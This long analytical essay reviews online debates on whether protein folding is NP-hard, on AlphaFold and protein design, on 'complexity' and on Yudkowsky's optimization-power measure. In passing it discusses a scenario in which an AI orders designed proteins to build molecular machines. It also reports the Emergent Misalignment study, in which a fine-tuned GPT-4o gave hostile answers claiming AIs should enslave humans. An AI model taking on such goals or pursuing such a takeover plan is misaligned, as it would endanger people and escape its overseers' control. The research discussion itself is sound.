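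The proofs concern the question "Given this chain and this number $k$, is there a fold with at least $k$ contacts?" The question is in NP because anyone can check a proposed fold by counting its contacts. To show that it is also NP-hard, Berger and Leighton used packing puzzles, which ask whether objects of various sizes fit into a limited number of bins. They translated each puzzle into a chain that can reach a certain number of contacts only if the objects fit. A fast method for every chain would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

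Real proteins fold in water, not on a grid. They have twenty kinds of amino acid, and other proteins called chaperones help some of them fold. The chains in the proof were designed to encode packing puzzles, and there is no reason to expect organisms to make anything like them. *NP-hard problems aren't always hard* points out that even if P ≠ NP, we can't infer how common the worst cases are. The proofs also concern finding the exact optimum, and William Hart and Sorin Istrail had already found a fast method that guarantees at least three eighths of the maximum number of contacts on the three-dimensional grid.

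### "Physically happened"

In 2013, LessWrong readers discussed Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a report about how much an AI gains by using its abilities to improve itself. One commenter asked for more computational complexity theory in the discussion. The commenter thought the speed of an AI takeoff might depend on how quickly NP-complete problems can be solved, and believed protein folding was one of them. Yudkowsky replied that "Protein folding cannot be NP-hard", because nobody knows of a way for physics to solve such problems, and folding needs no new physics.

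Another participant objected that the universe only needs to fold proteins, so it does not need a method that is fast in the worst case. The participant added that hard instances of many NP-complete problems are rare. When someone brought up the 1998 result, Yudkowsky replied that real proteins don't fold into their lowest-energy shape, and compared them to soap bubbles.

The comparison refers to a well-known mistake. If someone dips two glass plates joined by pegs into soapy water, the film that forms often traces the shortest network connecting the pegs. Finding that network, called a Steiner tree, is NP-hard, and Selmer Bringsjord and Joshua Taylor had argued from the soap film that P = NP. A participant in the thread quoted Aaronson's explanation of the error. A rock in a mountain crevice could often get lower by first rolling up and then down, but it doesn't, and soap films likewise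 get stuck in networks that no small change can shorten. The mistake is natural, and in *NP-complete Problems and Physics*, Aaronson (2019) lists how easily physical systems settle into their lowest-energy states among the usual reasons for feeling that P equals NP in real life.

Proteins can get stuck too, as in prion diseases. But Yudkowsky's reply was stronger than necessary, since he needed to claim only that proteins are not guaranteed to reach their lowest-energy shape. Christian Anfinsen shared a Nobel Prize for showing that an unfolded enzyme can refold by itself, and biochemists generally think that many small proteins do reach that shape. Natural selection tends to favor chains that fold well, because an organism gains nothing from making a chain that reliably gets stuck in a useless shape.

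Yudkowsky then made the much broader claim that nothing that has physically happened on Earth can have been NP-hard, whether it was a protein folding, an enzyme evolving or a brain solving a problem. He summed this up as "'Physically happened' = not NP-hard."

Tyrrell McAllister could not work out what this claim meant. McAllister pointed out that "NP-hard", read literally, cannot be meaningfully applied to individual events, so it is trivially true that no event is NP-hard. McAllister asked what it would look like if the universe did solve an NP-hard problem. Presumably it would take more than an actual salesman finding a route through particular cities.

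Other participants objected that the claim ignored problem size and running time. One said they could plan a four-stop tour without pen and paper, which is easy because there are only three tours to compare. Another noted that computers routinely solve hard instances that are not large, and could solve large ones without any new physics if given exponentially more time. On this view, the speed of folding alone doesn't show that the folding problem isn't NP-hard. Anyone arguing that must also say how folding time grows as the chains get longer.

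Some instances of NP-hard problems would take longer to solve than the stars will last, as someone replied, but many others are neither trivial nor hopeless. At a billion steps a second, and ignoring the memory it needs, Held and Karp's method for the travelling salesman problem takes about a quarter of an hour for thirty cities, twenty days for forty and ninety years for fifty, all far less than the billions of years evolution has had.

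A defensible version of Yudkowsky's claim is that no physical process quickly solves large, hard instances of an NP-hard problem. He moved towards this later in the thread, where he added "for large N and hard cases". Most complexity theorists would accept it. Cells fold many proteins in milliseconds, so if this version is right, either those proteins are not hard instances or folding is not a search for the lowest energy. Both are compatible with the 1998 proofs, so the speed of folding is no reason to doubt that the general problem is NP-hard.

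Proteins fold quickly in nature, but that does not mean an ordinary computer can predict folding quickly. One participant asked whether simulating quantum mechanics on such a computer takes exponential time. Another answered that complexity theorists generally think so, although nobody has proved it. If they are right, nature could quickly do something that a step-by-step simulation could not reproduce in a reasonable time.

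### A search through 380,000 variants

Yudkowsky separately argued that evolution's search for new proteins couldn't be NP-complete, because it usually proceeds by point mutations, which change one unit of a sequence. One commenter replied that random mutation can also breed good travelling-salesman tours, even though the travelling salesman problem is NP-hard. Another suggested that evolution's search might simply be slow and inefficient.

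In reply, Yudkowsky gave the example of a sequence of 20,000 units in which changing one unit produces something useful. Each position has 19 alternatives, so the search covers 19 × 20,000 = 380,000 variants, which he called "50 lightyears from being NP-hard". He later corrected the figures, because he had first written of 20,000 *bases*, the units of DNA. Bases come in four kinds, so each position has only three alternatives and there are 60,000 variants in all. He also did not know whether any significant protein was 20,000 amino acids long, though someone elsewhere in the thread had mentioned titin, a muscle protein with about 30,000.

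With either figure, the example shows that this particular search was easy. Searching every single change is easy for a sequence of any length, because doubling the length only doubles the number of variants. But small changes are also easy to search in problems that are certainly NP-hard. A tour of a thousand cities has 499,500 variants in which two cities trade places. A computer can check them all in moments and may find a shorter tour, but it probably won't be the shortest, and the travelling salesman problem is still just as hard in general.

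The difficulty of a search depends on how far the goal is from the starting point and whether there are useful steps on the way. A chain of 20,000 amino acids has about $7 \times 10^{10}$ possible double changes and $9 \times 10^{15}$ possible triple changes, and there are about $10^{26000}$ possible chains of that length. The search stays small if a series of single changes leads to the goal and each one is an improvement, but not if the goal requires ten changes that are useless until all of them are in place.

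Point mutations are still good evidence that the search has some structure. One participant had suggested that in the worst case, folding could behave like a secure hash, a cryptographic function whose output changes completely when any part of the input changes. Someone replied that evolution could not then have improved proteins by small steps, since each mutation would be a random draw from all the possibilities. The first participant was rightly convinced.

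It leaves open how much structure there is. A participant estimated how long an AI would take to design molecular machines, starting from a 2008 project that used the Rosetta software to design a rudimentary enzyme. The calculation gave two years on the computers of twenty years later, and ten minutes after allowing for better algorithms. But it assumed that the design would take $10^{25}$ operations, and the participant thought the number could be as low as $10^{21}$ if the problem could "factor nicely", or as high as $10^{40}$ if it could not. The ten-minute estimate therefore means very little.

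### Three problems with one name

A commenter pointed out that "the protein folding problem" could refer to several different problems, and listed four of them. Three of these matter for the argument about AI.

*Prediction* means working out what shape a given chain will take. Local forces pull the chain towards a stable shape, much as a marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl without taking every path. This resolves Levinthal's paradox, in which the number of possible shapes makes the task look hopeless. If each of a hundred units could take three positions, there would be $5 \times 10^{47}$ shapes, and a chain that went through them at random, at a trillion a second, would need more than $10^{28}$ years.

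*Energy minimisation* is the problem of finding a chain's lowest-energy shape, given a formula for its energy. The 1998 proofs are about this problem. The answer matches the chain's natural shape only if the formula is accurate and the chain doesn't get stuck in a higher-energy shape.

*Design* means finding a chain that will do a given job. Here too, whether the problem is NP-hard depends on which version is meant. In 1999, Jon Kleinberg published a polynomial-time method for a simplified version, in which one chooses the sequence of Hs and Ps with the lowest energy in a given target shape. That sequence might still have lower energy in some other shape. In 2002, Niles Pierce and Erik Winfree proved that a more detailed version is NP-hard, in which one chooses real amino acids and the positions of their side chains along a fixed backbone.

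The first step in Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario is to find DNA sequences whose proteins fill chosen roles. This requires designing proteins, which an AI that could only predict the shapes of given chains could not do. His observation that proteins fold quickly in nature is about prediction, and the critics' theorem is about energy minimisation, so we can't infer from either how hard it is to design a useful protein.

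Some participants saw this. One wrote that the worst case doesn't matter in nature, since a protein that takes forever to fold is of no use, but that it might matter to an AI trying to design arbitrary proteins. Yudkowsky asked why designing "Ribosomes 2.0" would require solving any hard cases of NP-hard problems when nature had produced ribosomes, the structures in cells that build proteins, without solving any. Another participant proposed a taboo on the phrase "solved a hard problem" and said instead that nature had produced a better replicator, which did not have to be the best possible one.

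The dispute over whether protein folding "is NP-hard" was largely verbal, since the people in the thread could agree about cells and about the theorem once they set the phrase aside. Their real disagreement was about design, and specifically about which problems an AI would have to solve. One commenter took Yudkowsky to be assuming that these problems would be easy in principle, or too small for statements about growth rates to matter, and wrote that both assumptions needed justification. Yudkowsky replied that his model of an intelligence explosion didn't include anyone attempting anything NP-hard, except for trivial instances of size 20 or so.

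The best argument for Yudkowsky's side came from a participant who noted that a designer can choose which proteins to use. An AI might pick a chain with such a strong pull towards the intended shape that even a crude simulation would predict it correctly. A hardness proof shows that any fast method must fail on some chains, but a designer needs only one that works. The argument doesn't show that suitable chains exist for every job in a molecular factory, and nobody in 2013 knew whether they did.

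### What AlphaFold settled

Before deep learning, the protein folding problem seemed likely to frustrate computational chemists for many decades, according to ASBMB's *AI makes huge progress predicting how proteins fold*. In November 2020, Google DeepMind announced that AlphaFold 2 had reached unprecedented accuracy. In a blind test on proteins whose structures laboratories had worked out but not yet published, its typical error in backbone position was about the width of an atom. Outeiral (2026) calls AlphaFold 2 the most significant advance in computational biology this century.

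In *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough*, Outeiral attributes AlphaFold 2's success to evolutionary records. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein and one mutates, the other must often mutate as well, or the protein may fall apart. AlphaFold 2 can compare a sequence with its relatives in other organisms, find pairs that change together, and infer that they are close to each other. It does not search for the lowest-energy fold or simulate the chain's movements.

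An AI far below human level in most respects predicted the shapes of most natural proteins without a fast method for every conceivable chain. This is strong evidence against the practical conclusion critics drew from NP-hardness. But it doesn't show that Yudkowsky was right to say folding "cannot be NP-hard", because the 1998 proofs never implied that natural proteins were hard to predict.

Yudkowsky later pointed out that he had been on record since 2008 as expecting superintelligences to crack protein folding, and that AlphaFold 2 had done it with far less than superintelligence. In the discussion that followed, someone objected that the system relied on related natural sequences, which are not available for a protein invented from scratch. The respondent conceded that, at that level, AlphaFold 2 had not cracked the full problem, because nobody could specify a chemical function and get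 a protein that performed it. The 2008 scenario requires solving that full problem, which is protein design.

Yudkowsky argued that evolution kept finding proteins that fold, so the problem must have enough regularity for machine learning to exploit. *A Critique of Yudkowsky's Protein Folding Heuristic*, apparently written in 2025 by the LessWrong user milanrosko, objects that this shows at most that the proteins life uses are regular. Those proteins belong to a few thousand families of shapes, which billions of years of selection have filtered. AlphaFold was trained on an enormous amount of data from that small region, and milanrosko argues that its predictions might be useless outside it.

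That is a fair objection to the inference from evolution to all proteins. But milanrosko also held that a method specialised to natural proteins must fail outside them, and no theorem establishes this. A commenter pointed out that the set of natural proteins could be enlarged in many ways, and that complexity theory does not guarantee that any particular new protein would be hard to predict. milanrosko replied that the argument rested more on the information in the training data than on NP-hardness. On whether machine learning would one day produce Yudkowsky's molecular machines, milanrosko wrote, "Could be, could be not."

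### Proteins that evolution never made

Experiments with new proteins test this directly. Wolfram (2025) recounts that in 2021 the biochemist David Baker's group started with random sequences and repeatedly altered them until a neural network predicted that they would fold into definite shapes. The group did this 2,000 times and chose 129 of the results to make in the laboratory. Of these, 27 behaved as if they had folded as intended, and the three whose structures the group determined in detail closely matched the predictions. The network had been trained on natural proteins, so its predictions did extend beyond them. But the group chose sequences whose structures the network predicted with high confidence, and these may be much easier cases than a typical functional protein.

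The experiment shows that software can invent proteins that fold, even without a breakthrough on NP-hard problems, but it leaves open whether an AI could design a molecular factory, whose parts would also have to fit together, move and keep working in a crowded liquid.

Even for folding alone, only about one design in five worked, and the group had to test them in the laboratory to find out which. Suppose, generously, that a machine needs only ten new proteins and that each design has an independent one-in-five chance of working. An AI that orders one design for each protein has about one chance in ten million of getting all ten right. If it can test twenty designs for each protein and keep the ones that work, its chance is about 89%, but that takes two hundred tests. The AI in Yudkowsky's scenario can order proteins by email, so it could presumably order tests too, but it would have to wait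 for the laboratory to run them.

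## Three meanings of "complexity" on the SL4 mailing list

In the disputes over NP-hardness and protein folding, "complexity" meant how quickly the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. In the summer of 2005, people on SL4 also argued about complexity in the sense used by scientists who study ant colonies, economies and other systems with many interacting parts. Richard Loosemore, a cognitive scientist, held that any intelligent machine would be such a system, so nobody could prove in advance that it would be safe. Others borrowed a third meaning, from the mathematics of information, to argue that an AI cut off from the world could not improve itself.

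### The Game of Life

An object can be complex in one of these senses and simple in another. The Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented around 1970, runs on an unlimited grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. All other cells die or stay dead.

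The glider, a pattern of five live cells, reappears one cell further along the diagonal every four steps, forever. The R-pentomino, also five cells, grows into a shifting mess that takes 1,103 steps to settle down, a number people found by running the game rather than from a formula. This makes Life a standard example of a **complex system**, in which many simple parts interact and their joint behaviour is hard to derive from the rules. Chalmers proposed a similar definition of "emergence": simple low-level mechanisms, combined in simple ways, produce complex and interesting high-level function. An office program written in COBOL also runs on simple circuits, but it seems less emergent to him because a programmer supplied its intricate organisation.

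The **Kolmogorov complexity** of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. By this measure, everything that grows from the R-pentomino is simple. The program needs only the rules, the five starting cells and the number of steps, and 1,103 takes only 11 bits in binary. A thousand-by-thousand square of cells filled in by coin tosses would almost certainly need about a million bits, because there would be no shorter way to describe it than listing the cells.

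Computational complexity applies to questions about the game. Working out which cells are alive after $n$ steps is fairly easy. A small pattern spreads by at most one cell a step in each direction, so the work grows no faster than about $n^3$. But no program can tell, for every starting pattern, whether it will eventually die out. People have built patterns in Life that work as general-purpose computers, so such a program would solve the halting problem, the problem of telling whether a given computer program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve it in every case.

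### An argument from closed systems

In *Complexity and Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky described an argument against self-improvement based on Kolmogorov complexity. A system with no input and no source of true randomness cannot increase its Kolmogorov complexity. An AI in a sealed box therefore cannot become more complex, and supposedly cannot become more intelligent either.

The mathematical premise is correct, apart from the few bits needed to state how many steps the system has run, but the step from complexity to intelligence is flawed. Yudkowsky pointed out that adding "a bucket of random bits" to a mind would raise its Kolmogorov complexity without teaching it anything. He also imagined a program that holds an evolutionary tournament among $10^{44}$ simulated organisms and prints out the winner. The winner's Kolmogorov complexity would be no higher than the program's, however capable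 the winner was.

A more technical version of the argument used the halting problem. If a machine correctly decides, for every program up to a certain size, whether it halts, the machine's own complexity can't be much less than that size. Solving more cases therefore eventually requires more complexity, but adding complexity doesn't ensure that a machine will solve more cases, as some people concluded. Yudkowsky accepted that a mind without senses would face some mathematical limit, but thought it lay beyond the abilities of even a civilisation far larger than the visible universe.

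He thought people found the argument convincing because "complexity" already made them picture an impressive machine full of wheels and gears. They then applied a theorem about program length to that image.

### Loosemore's case against guarantees

Loosemore (2005), in *The Relevance of Complex Systems*, wrote "Complex" with a capital C to distinguish it from "merely complicated". He meant systems of many nearly identical units that each compute a little, exchange messages and adapt. He wrote that most of these systems behave chaotically and others quickly get stuck in one state. A few show orderly behaviour that nobody seems able to derive mathematically from the rules for the units. He thought no set of equations would ever turn the rules of Conway's Game of Life into a description of all the regular forms that appear in it.

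The designers on SL4 wanted an AI that was Bayesian as a whole, meaning that it would revise its beliefs as probability theory requires. They often assumed that its parts should be Bayesian too. Loosemore compared building an AI this way to covering a gently curved surface with flat tiles, which fit well in any small area but not over the whole. He thought such an AI might work for a while with knowledge its programmers had put in, then gradually stop working as it learned from the world. If working AIs were Complex, he concluded, "guarantees are impossible", although there might be other indications that an AI was friendly.

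The warning about parts and wholes was reasonable, but it doesn't follow that guarantees are impossible. One counterexample is the glider gun, a pattern Bill Gosper found in Conway's Game of Life in 1970. Every thirty steps it returns to its original shape, having sent off one new glider that never comes back. Checking those thirty steps proves that the gun will produce gliders forever, even though no method can predict the fate of every pattern. As with NP-hardness, we can infer little about one instance from a result about a whole class, especially if somebody chose that instance because it was easy to analyse.

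Loosemore later cited a news report about physicists who had found properties "simply decoupled from the fundamental interactions" of a system. Any AI that people build will be finite, but the same report quoted a scientist named Barrow, who thought it unclear what the results meant for finite systems, and one of the physicists agreed.

Loosemore also argued from experience in a second message in the thread. He wrote that researchers had studied vast numbers of adaptive systems and found that their overall behaviour tended to be very different from their local mechanisms, and that an AI that was Bayesian at both levels would be a "freak". This is some evidence, but people who study complex systems look for ones that behave surprisingly. Engineers also build adaptive systems that they can analyse, such as the echo cancellers in telephone networks, which continually adjust themselves. Under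 stated assumptions, engineers can prove that the adjustments settle down. But an echo canceller is much simpler than a mind, so it doesn't show that the same would be possible for an AI.

In August 2006, Loosemore reposted the argument with a postscript. Loosemore (2006), in *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4*, no longer insisted that a full Bayesian AI must be complex. He said there were "overwhelming indications" that it would be, but added that "at the end of the day, it might not be the case". This weaker claim is a forecast, so it leaves room for the other side to try to build one that isn't complex.

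### Yudkowsky's demand for an example

Yudkowsky asked for one piece of technical understanding from "chaos theory" that would help someone make better-than-random guesses about specific observable outcomes. Loosemore replied that chaos theory was a different field, irrelevant to AI, and that he now had no idea what Yudkowsky had taken him to mean.

Two weeks earlier, Phil Goetz had offered three examples of what complex systems theory might predict about a mind. One was that an AI's goals, plotted by importance, would follow a power law, with many minor goals and a few very important ones. Yudkowsky called these the first three interesting, falsifiable claims he had ever heard about the theory and intelligence, and asked whether there was any evidence for them. Goetz (2005), in *Terms of debate for Complex Systems Issues*, answered, "I just made them up."

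Goetz did know of exact results about simpler systems. If the cells of an endless square grid are filled at random, an infinite connected group first appears when about 59.3% of them are full if each cell has four neighbours, or about 40.7% if each has eight. (Goetz mistakenly gave 59.3% for eight neighbours.) But Goetz had "no good reason" to think that the importance of goals followed a power law, and nobody on the list had a precise prediction from the theory about minds.

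Yudkowsky also challenged Loosemore to name three subtleties of intelligence, and offered to explain how an ideal Bayesian reasoner with infinite computing power would handle each. Loosemore compared this to Ptolemy's followers, who could have matched any planet's path by adding endless epicycles, or circles upon circles. Yudkowsky answered that ellipses are better than epicycles because they are simpler. If ellipses took too much computation, he argued, astronomers would have to use epicycles as an approximation, but they would make better approximations if they knew that the planets really moved in ellipses.

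Loosemore then said he had never claimed that an infinitely large Bayesian computer would be unable to handle anything. The two did not disagree about infinite computers, so the exchange about epicycles was irrelevant. For finite ones, Loosemore challenged his opponents to build a Bayesian AI that formed its own concepts and show that it worked, which they could not do. He dismissed Yudkowsky's demand for a predictive equation as a failure to understand the argument. That was partly fair, since someone who says that behaviour can't be derived can hardly be expected to derive it. But his remark that such AIs would seize up was a prediction, and he could have made it more precise.

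In *The Futility of Emergence* (2007), Yudkowsky extended his complaint to anyone who explains intelligence by calling it "emergent". He didn't object to saying that something "emerges from" a specific, detailed model, but thought the noun "emergence" alone gave no new predictions. This is a good criticism of emergence as an explanation, but it doesn't answer Loosemore's main argument, which used emergence as a reason to distrust other people's designs.

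### Goals and behaviour

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel clarified the dispute by defining an unpredictable emergent phenomenon as behaviour that we know could in principle be predicted from the parts, but only by an extremely difficult computation. Whether something is emergent then depends on the available computing power. Any modern computer can run the R-pentomino for 1,103 steps in well under a second, so its outcome is not emergent for someone who has one. But Loosemore wanted a derivation that did not involve running the system. This distinction matters for AI because the simplest way to find out what an AI will do is to switch it on, and the people asking for proofs wanted to know whether it was safe before switching it on.

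Michael Wilson quoted Goertzel's definition in September 2005 and then set out his own position and, to a lesser extent, that of the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation. Wilson (2005) explained in *Is complex emergence necessary for AGI?* that the institute needed to know that an AI's goals would stay within certain bounds as the AI changed itself, but did not need to predict what it would do or think, just as a taxi passenger can know the destination without being able to predict the route.

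Wilson gave two reasons for wanting more than confidence. He thought goals would drift unpredictably unless designers tightly constrained them, and that people who feel sure something will work, without a technical argument for why, are usually wrong. His solution was to restrict how an AI's components could interact, so that any combination of rational components would also be rational. This ruled out most of the powerful techniques he knew, including evolutionary algorithms and some kinds of neural network. Wilson believed he had found good replacements, but presented this as his opinion.

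People who build computers inside Life do something similar. They use streams of gliders as signals, and space them so that the gliders collide only in ways the builders already understand. The machines are predictable, but enormous and slow. Wilson had the same worry about AI. He thought that verifiable designs were probably possible with unlimited computing power, and that the "critical question" was whether any of them would run on real computers. Computational complexity therefore did matter to the dispute, as a question about how much extra computing power the safety restrictions would require.

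Wilson conceded that the brain is a complex system, that an AI could be complex in some respects and not others, and that people could probably build an AI through "emergence", given enough computing power, neuroscience or luck. He thought this would be a very bad idea, because the AI's goals would probably be harmful to people. If verification proved impossible, he said, developers should use the best probabilistic methods available, or perhaps first find ways to make humans more intelligent.

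### What they still disagreed about

Much of the disagreement disappears when the two positions are restated without the words "complexity" and "predict". Loosemore said that nobody could work out the overall behaviour of a learning machine from its local rules. Wilson agreed that nobody could work out the detailed behaviour, and claimed only that for some designs one could work out what the machine would aim at.

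But Loosemore doubted that too. In *On the dangers of AI (Phase 2)*, from August 2005, he argued that an AI which understood its own motives could rewrite them, and that its final motives were "quite probably not determined" by the ones it started with. He also predicted there that the AI would probably choose compassion for other sentient beings. He was evidently willing to forecast a machine's goals without forecasting its actions, so he was objecting to guarantees. Even people who wanted to build in a friendly goal doubted its stability. *Novamente goal system*, a 2002 SL4 message about one AI design, explained how to make an AI pursue friendliness avidly, but called the goal's stability under self-modification a "major weak point".

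The real dispute was whether developers could build a capable AI using only designs whose goals they can verify. Wilson expected work on such designs to succeed eventually, while Loosemore expected it to fail as soon as the system had to learn about the world. One working example would have proved Loosemore wrong, though no number of failures would have proved Wilson's goal impossible.

Loosemore and Wilson also disagreed about what to do in the meantime. When Loosemore wrote in October 2005 that "Proofs are for mathematicians", Wilson answered in *Loosemore's Proposal* that verifiable AIs would be more like software than like organisms. Loosemore wanted tools for building a hundred different designs a week and comparing them. Researchers would put small versions in virtual worlds, look for signs of breakdown and perhaps follow the machines' "thoughts". Wilson thought that finding a safe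 motivational system by trial and error would "probably get everyone killed", though he admitted later that day that he had no workable theory of friendly AI either, and said that the institute was making steady progress on precursors to one. Yudkowsky also held, in *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), that testing could not guarantee that an AI had acquired the intended values.

### Systems that developers train

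The leading AI systems of the 2020s are closer to what Loosemore described. Developers write the training procedure, which then sets billions of numbers that nobody chose individually. The local rules are mostly multiplication and addition, and anyone with a copy of the model can work out its next answer by running it, but nobody can do this for every question users might ask. Developers rely heavily on tests, but also look inside the models and read their written reasoning, much as Loosemore had hoped to do. This is evidence that he was right about how people would build capable AI. It is weaker evidence that verifiable designs cannot work, because Wilson had also expected the other approach to be feasible.

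Training can also change a model's apparent goals in ways its developers do not expect. *Emergent Misalignment* (Jan Betley and colleagues, 2025) describes training OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code containing security flaws that the answers did not mention. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers about a fifth of the time, including claims that AIs should enslave humans. The effect did not appear when users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The paper offers some clues to the cause but calls a comprehensive explanation an open challenge.

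Wilson could accept not knowing which words a model would choose, but he most wanted to predict what it would favour. Here a narrow change in training altered what the model seemed to favour, and researchers did not predict this but learned of it by testing the finished model. Explaining such effects afterwards is useful, but Wilson wanted assurance before a system was switched on. To provide that, developers would have to either build a verifiable system that can compete with trained ones or learn to verify the goals that training produces. Nobody has yet done either for a system of general ability.

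## Optimization power and the attempt to measure it in bits

Wilson's taxi passenger could predict the destination without predicting the route. In 2008 Yudkowsky based an account of intelligence on this kind of prediction and called anything that reliably reaches such an outcome an "optimization process". "Optimization" already had an exact meaning in mathematics, where it refers to a type of problem rather than a degree of ability.

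### Stated and inferred objectives

An optimization problem in mathematics has a set of permitted options and an objective, which gives each option a score. Someone with 40 metres of fence who wants the largest rectangular field chooses a width $x$ between 0 and 20 metres, and the objective is the area, $x(20 - x)$. An optimization method is a procedure for finding the option with the highest score. Calculus gives the answer, 10 metres, immediately, and a computer could also find it by trying one width after another. This width is optimal because it gives 100 square metres and every other width gives less. People usually compare methods by how close each gets to the best score and how many trials or how much time it needs.

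In a June 2008 post on Overcoming Bias, Yudkowsky wrote that a mind's power is its ability to hit small targets in a large space. The space contains possible futures if the mind is planning, and possible designs if it is inventing. An **optimization process** in this sense is anything that reliably produces outcomes ranking high in some preference ordering, so both natural selection and an engineer qualify. An observer infers this ordering without a stated objective or a list of options.

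*Optimization* (Yudkowsky, 2008) uses the example of a Toyota Corolla, which has roughly $10^{29}$ atoms. Almost every other arrangement of those atoms would be useless to a driver, and even shuffling the parts of the air conditioner would nearly always make the car worse. Yudkowsky called the Corolla *optimized* because its designers had to find one of the tiny fraction of arrangements that make a working car, though it is not optimal, since better cars are possible. He thought it useful to describe a process as optimizing when its goals are a better guide to what will happen than its internal workings. For example, a spectator can predict that the chess computer Deep Blue will win without being able to predict its moves.

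Yudkowsky warned in June that "Neither evolution nor humans have consistent utility functions", meaning scores for outcomes that would account for all their choices, and that describing them in these terms was therefore an approximation. A commenter called Silas quoted the warning in September, after Lara Foster imagined schoolgirls who prefer Billy to Joey, Joey to Micky and Micky to Billy. In this circle, the girls prefer one rival to each boy, so no choice counts as more successful than any other. Yudkowsky agreed that nobody can interpret a process as optimizing while it goes round such a circle.

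### Counting bits

The September post already contained a way to measure this power, and Yudkowsky set it out more fully on 27 October in *Measuring Optimization Power*. One takes the outcome that the process achieved, $x$, and asks how likely an outcome at least as good would have been without any optimization:

$$\text{optimization power} = -\log_2 P(\text{an outcome at least as good as } x)$$

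If there are 1,024 equally likely outcomes, the probability is the share of them that are at least as good as the one being scored. The best outcome scores $-\log_2(1/1024) = 10$ bits. The fourth best scores 8 bits, since four outcomes are at least as good, and the worst scores zero. Each additional bit halves the share, so 20 bits corresponds to a share of about one in a million.

Treating the outcomes as equally likely is a choice, and the score depends on it. Suppose the outcomes are the settings of ten switches, and the best setting has all ten on. If an untouched switch is as likely to be on as off, someone who turns them all on scores 10 bits. If untouched switches are on nine times out of ten, all ten will be on 35% of the time without anyone's help, and the same result scores 1.5 bits. If they are on only one time in ten, it scores 33 bits. For real processes, it is often unclear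 which baseline to use. Rating a taxi driver, for example, requires assuming what the car would have done without the driver, which could be turning at random at each junction or staying parked.

A random pick from 1,024 equally likely outcomes scores about 1.4 bits on average, so a low score is little evidence of optimization. One commenter on the October post found a subtler problem with using the score as evidence. If any optimizer capable of affecting the result would have scored at least 100 bits, then an outcome worth 10 bits is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance does that well only once in 1,024 tries. To judge whether an optimizer was at work, one also needs to know what score it would probably have achieved.

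Hanson noticed in September that an observer who may attribute any preferences can explain any behaviour as optimization. Thirty coin tosses produce some particular sequence, and if a mind wanted exactly that sequence, it has apparently exerted 30 bits of optimization power. Yudkowsky replied that attributing preferences is worthwhile only if it shortens the total description of events. Stating which sequence the mind wanted takes 30 bits, as many as stating the sequence itself, so the description gets no shorter. This is a good answer, but it makes the score informative only when the observer has independent reasons to think the process has those preferences.

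The score depends only on the ranking of outcomes, not on how much better one is than another. Yudkowsky's example is a switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed, and is equally likely to be in either position. Setting it correctly takes one bit, while putting a shuffled pack of cards into a chosen order takes about 226 bits, even though far less depends on the result.

Yudkowsky did not expect anyone to calculate exact scores outside small, formal problems. He offered the measure as a "gold standard", just as exact probability calculations are a standard for reasoning even though nobody can carry them out in full. That is reasonable for a definition, but people who used the term in arguments about AI were relying on a quantity they could not measure, in a unit borrowed from information theory.

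### High scores on easy problems

Shane Legg, an AI researcher who worked on defining machine intelligence and later co-founded DeepMind, objected that a small target is not necessarily hard to hit. If the search space slopes smoothly towards the best point, a simple program can follow the slope there, however large the space is. But a bigger target in a smaller space may be practically impossible to find if nothing indicates where it is.

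Phil Goetz gave the example of making a list of numbers as close to zero as possible. Suppose the list has 1,000 whole numbers, each with 1,024 possible values. Only one list consists entirely of zeros, so producing it scores 10,000 bits, though a beginner could write the program. Now suppose that beating a chess champion took forty moves, and that only one of thirty possible moves was good enough each time. Winning this unrealistically demanding game would score only 196 bits.

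Yudkowsky answered that Legg was conflating how difficult a problem feels, how much optimization power goes into solving it, and how much intelligence that takes. Deep Blue's programmers only had to press a button to win another game, but Deep Blue still had to steer each game to a win. Writing Deep Blue might seem as trivial as Goetz's exercise to a sufficiently good programmer, but that would not make Deep Blue any worse at chess. He also suggested giving more weight in the baseline to the solutions a searcher would try first, so that an obvious solution would no longer count as improbable.

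That adjustment would fix Goetz's example, but it changes what the number measures. With equal weights, the score depends on the size of the target, and a trivial program can outscore a chess champion. Basing the weights on what seems obvious makes the score depend instead on the abilities of whoever chose them. Yudkowsky acknowledged this when he described choosing such a baseline as "bringing your own intelligence into the problem".

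In October, another commenter, whom Yudkowsky addressed as Toby, compared the task of outputting ten million identical bits with that of outputting ten million bits that play as a pleasant song. Only two sequences solve the first task, so it counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimization, while the song counts as fewer because there are vastly more pleasant songs. Yudkowsky replied that the first task would be harder for someone who could only submit random sequences to a tester and learn whether they had passed. That's right, but such a searcher has no information about the structure of the problem. If the tester also reported how many neighbouring bits differed, the searcher could fix them one by one.

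Legg remarked that only a strong believer in "no free lunch" theorems could deny his point. These theorems cover the case where every possible assignment of scores to options is equally likely. All search methods that never repeat a trial then do equally well on average, and any of them takes about 512 trials to find the best of 1,024 options. In this case, the size of the target determines how long the search takes. But the problems people care about usually have some structure, which is why solvers can find nearly optimal tours of a million cities.

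Yudkowsky used checkers to argue that the objection was absurd. Programmers had recently produced a program that provably played the game correctly, so by his critics' reasoning, he wrote, playing checkers now required "no optimization power". Tim Tyler thought he meant it and answered that a known solution doesn't remove the need for optimization to produce it. Yudkowsky, who had agreed all along, then explained that he considered the program an optimization process, and the most powerful one possible for checkers from the normal starting position.

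Much of the argument with Legg was also a dispute over a word, in this case "power". He and Yudkowsky both accepted that a simple program can hit a tiny target on an easy problem without being good at other problems. But Yudkowsky had introduced his measure as a way "to quantify the power of a mind", so Legg could fairly expect something with an enormous score to be a powerful mind, even though a score on one task can't be used to predict the score on another.

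### The cost of the search

Tyler's main complaint was that the measure left out the number of trials, the time taken and the resources used. By this measure, he wrote, the best algorithm is usually an exhaustive search, which tries every option and picks the best one. He asked why anyone would call it "power" rather than, say, "factor".

The September post gave a partial answer by using "optimization power" for the result and "intelligence" for efficiency, which Yudkowsky suggested measuring by dividing the power by the resources used. He rated natural selection as powerful but stupid because it produced the butterfly, which human engineers still cannot build, but its designs took billions of years and the lives of countless organisms.

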